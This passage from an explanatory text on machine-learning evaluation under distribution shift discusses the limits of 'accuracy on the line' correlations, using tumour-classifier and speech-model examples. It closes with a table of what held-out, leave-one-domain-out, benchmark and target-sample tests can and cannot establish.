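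Miller and colleagues found weaker relationships for some artificial corruptions of images and for the *WILDS* tumour data. Other exceptions appear among models with nearly equal source accuracy. For example, of the six runs of one speech model, the best on audiobooks was the worst on Common Voice. A line fitted across weak and strong models can therefore justify discarding the weak ones without helping to choose among the strongest.

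Even a perfect line does not give the developer an error rate without labelled target data, because its slope and height depend on the target. The tumour classifier had very different accuracies at its two new hospitals, so no single line could have predicted both from its accuracy at the training hospitals. The developer could assume that the fourth hospital shares a line with an earlier one, but that would be another assumption about how the target resembles the sources.

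The table sets out what each kind of test can and cannot establish.

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples of the sources | The error on the source domains, precisely | The error on a new domain, or the right choice of model if a useful correlation may reverse |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | A rough average error of the training procedure on new domains, if domains are random draws | The error of the final model, or anything about kinds of domain missing from the sources |
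| Finished classifier on untouched random domains | A limit on the share of domains at which it fails, such as 5% after 59 passes | Which domains those are, or how it performs in a different population of domains |
| Public benchmark | Which methods did better on its targets from a given pretrained network | That the targets were unseen, or that the ranking holds for other kinds of shift |
| Accuracy on the line | A rough ranking of models for targets where the pattern holds | Whether it holds at a new target, or how low accuracy will be there |
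| Labelled random sample from the target | The target error, within 10 points in both directions with 185 examples | The error after the hospital changes its patients or equipment |
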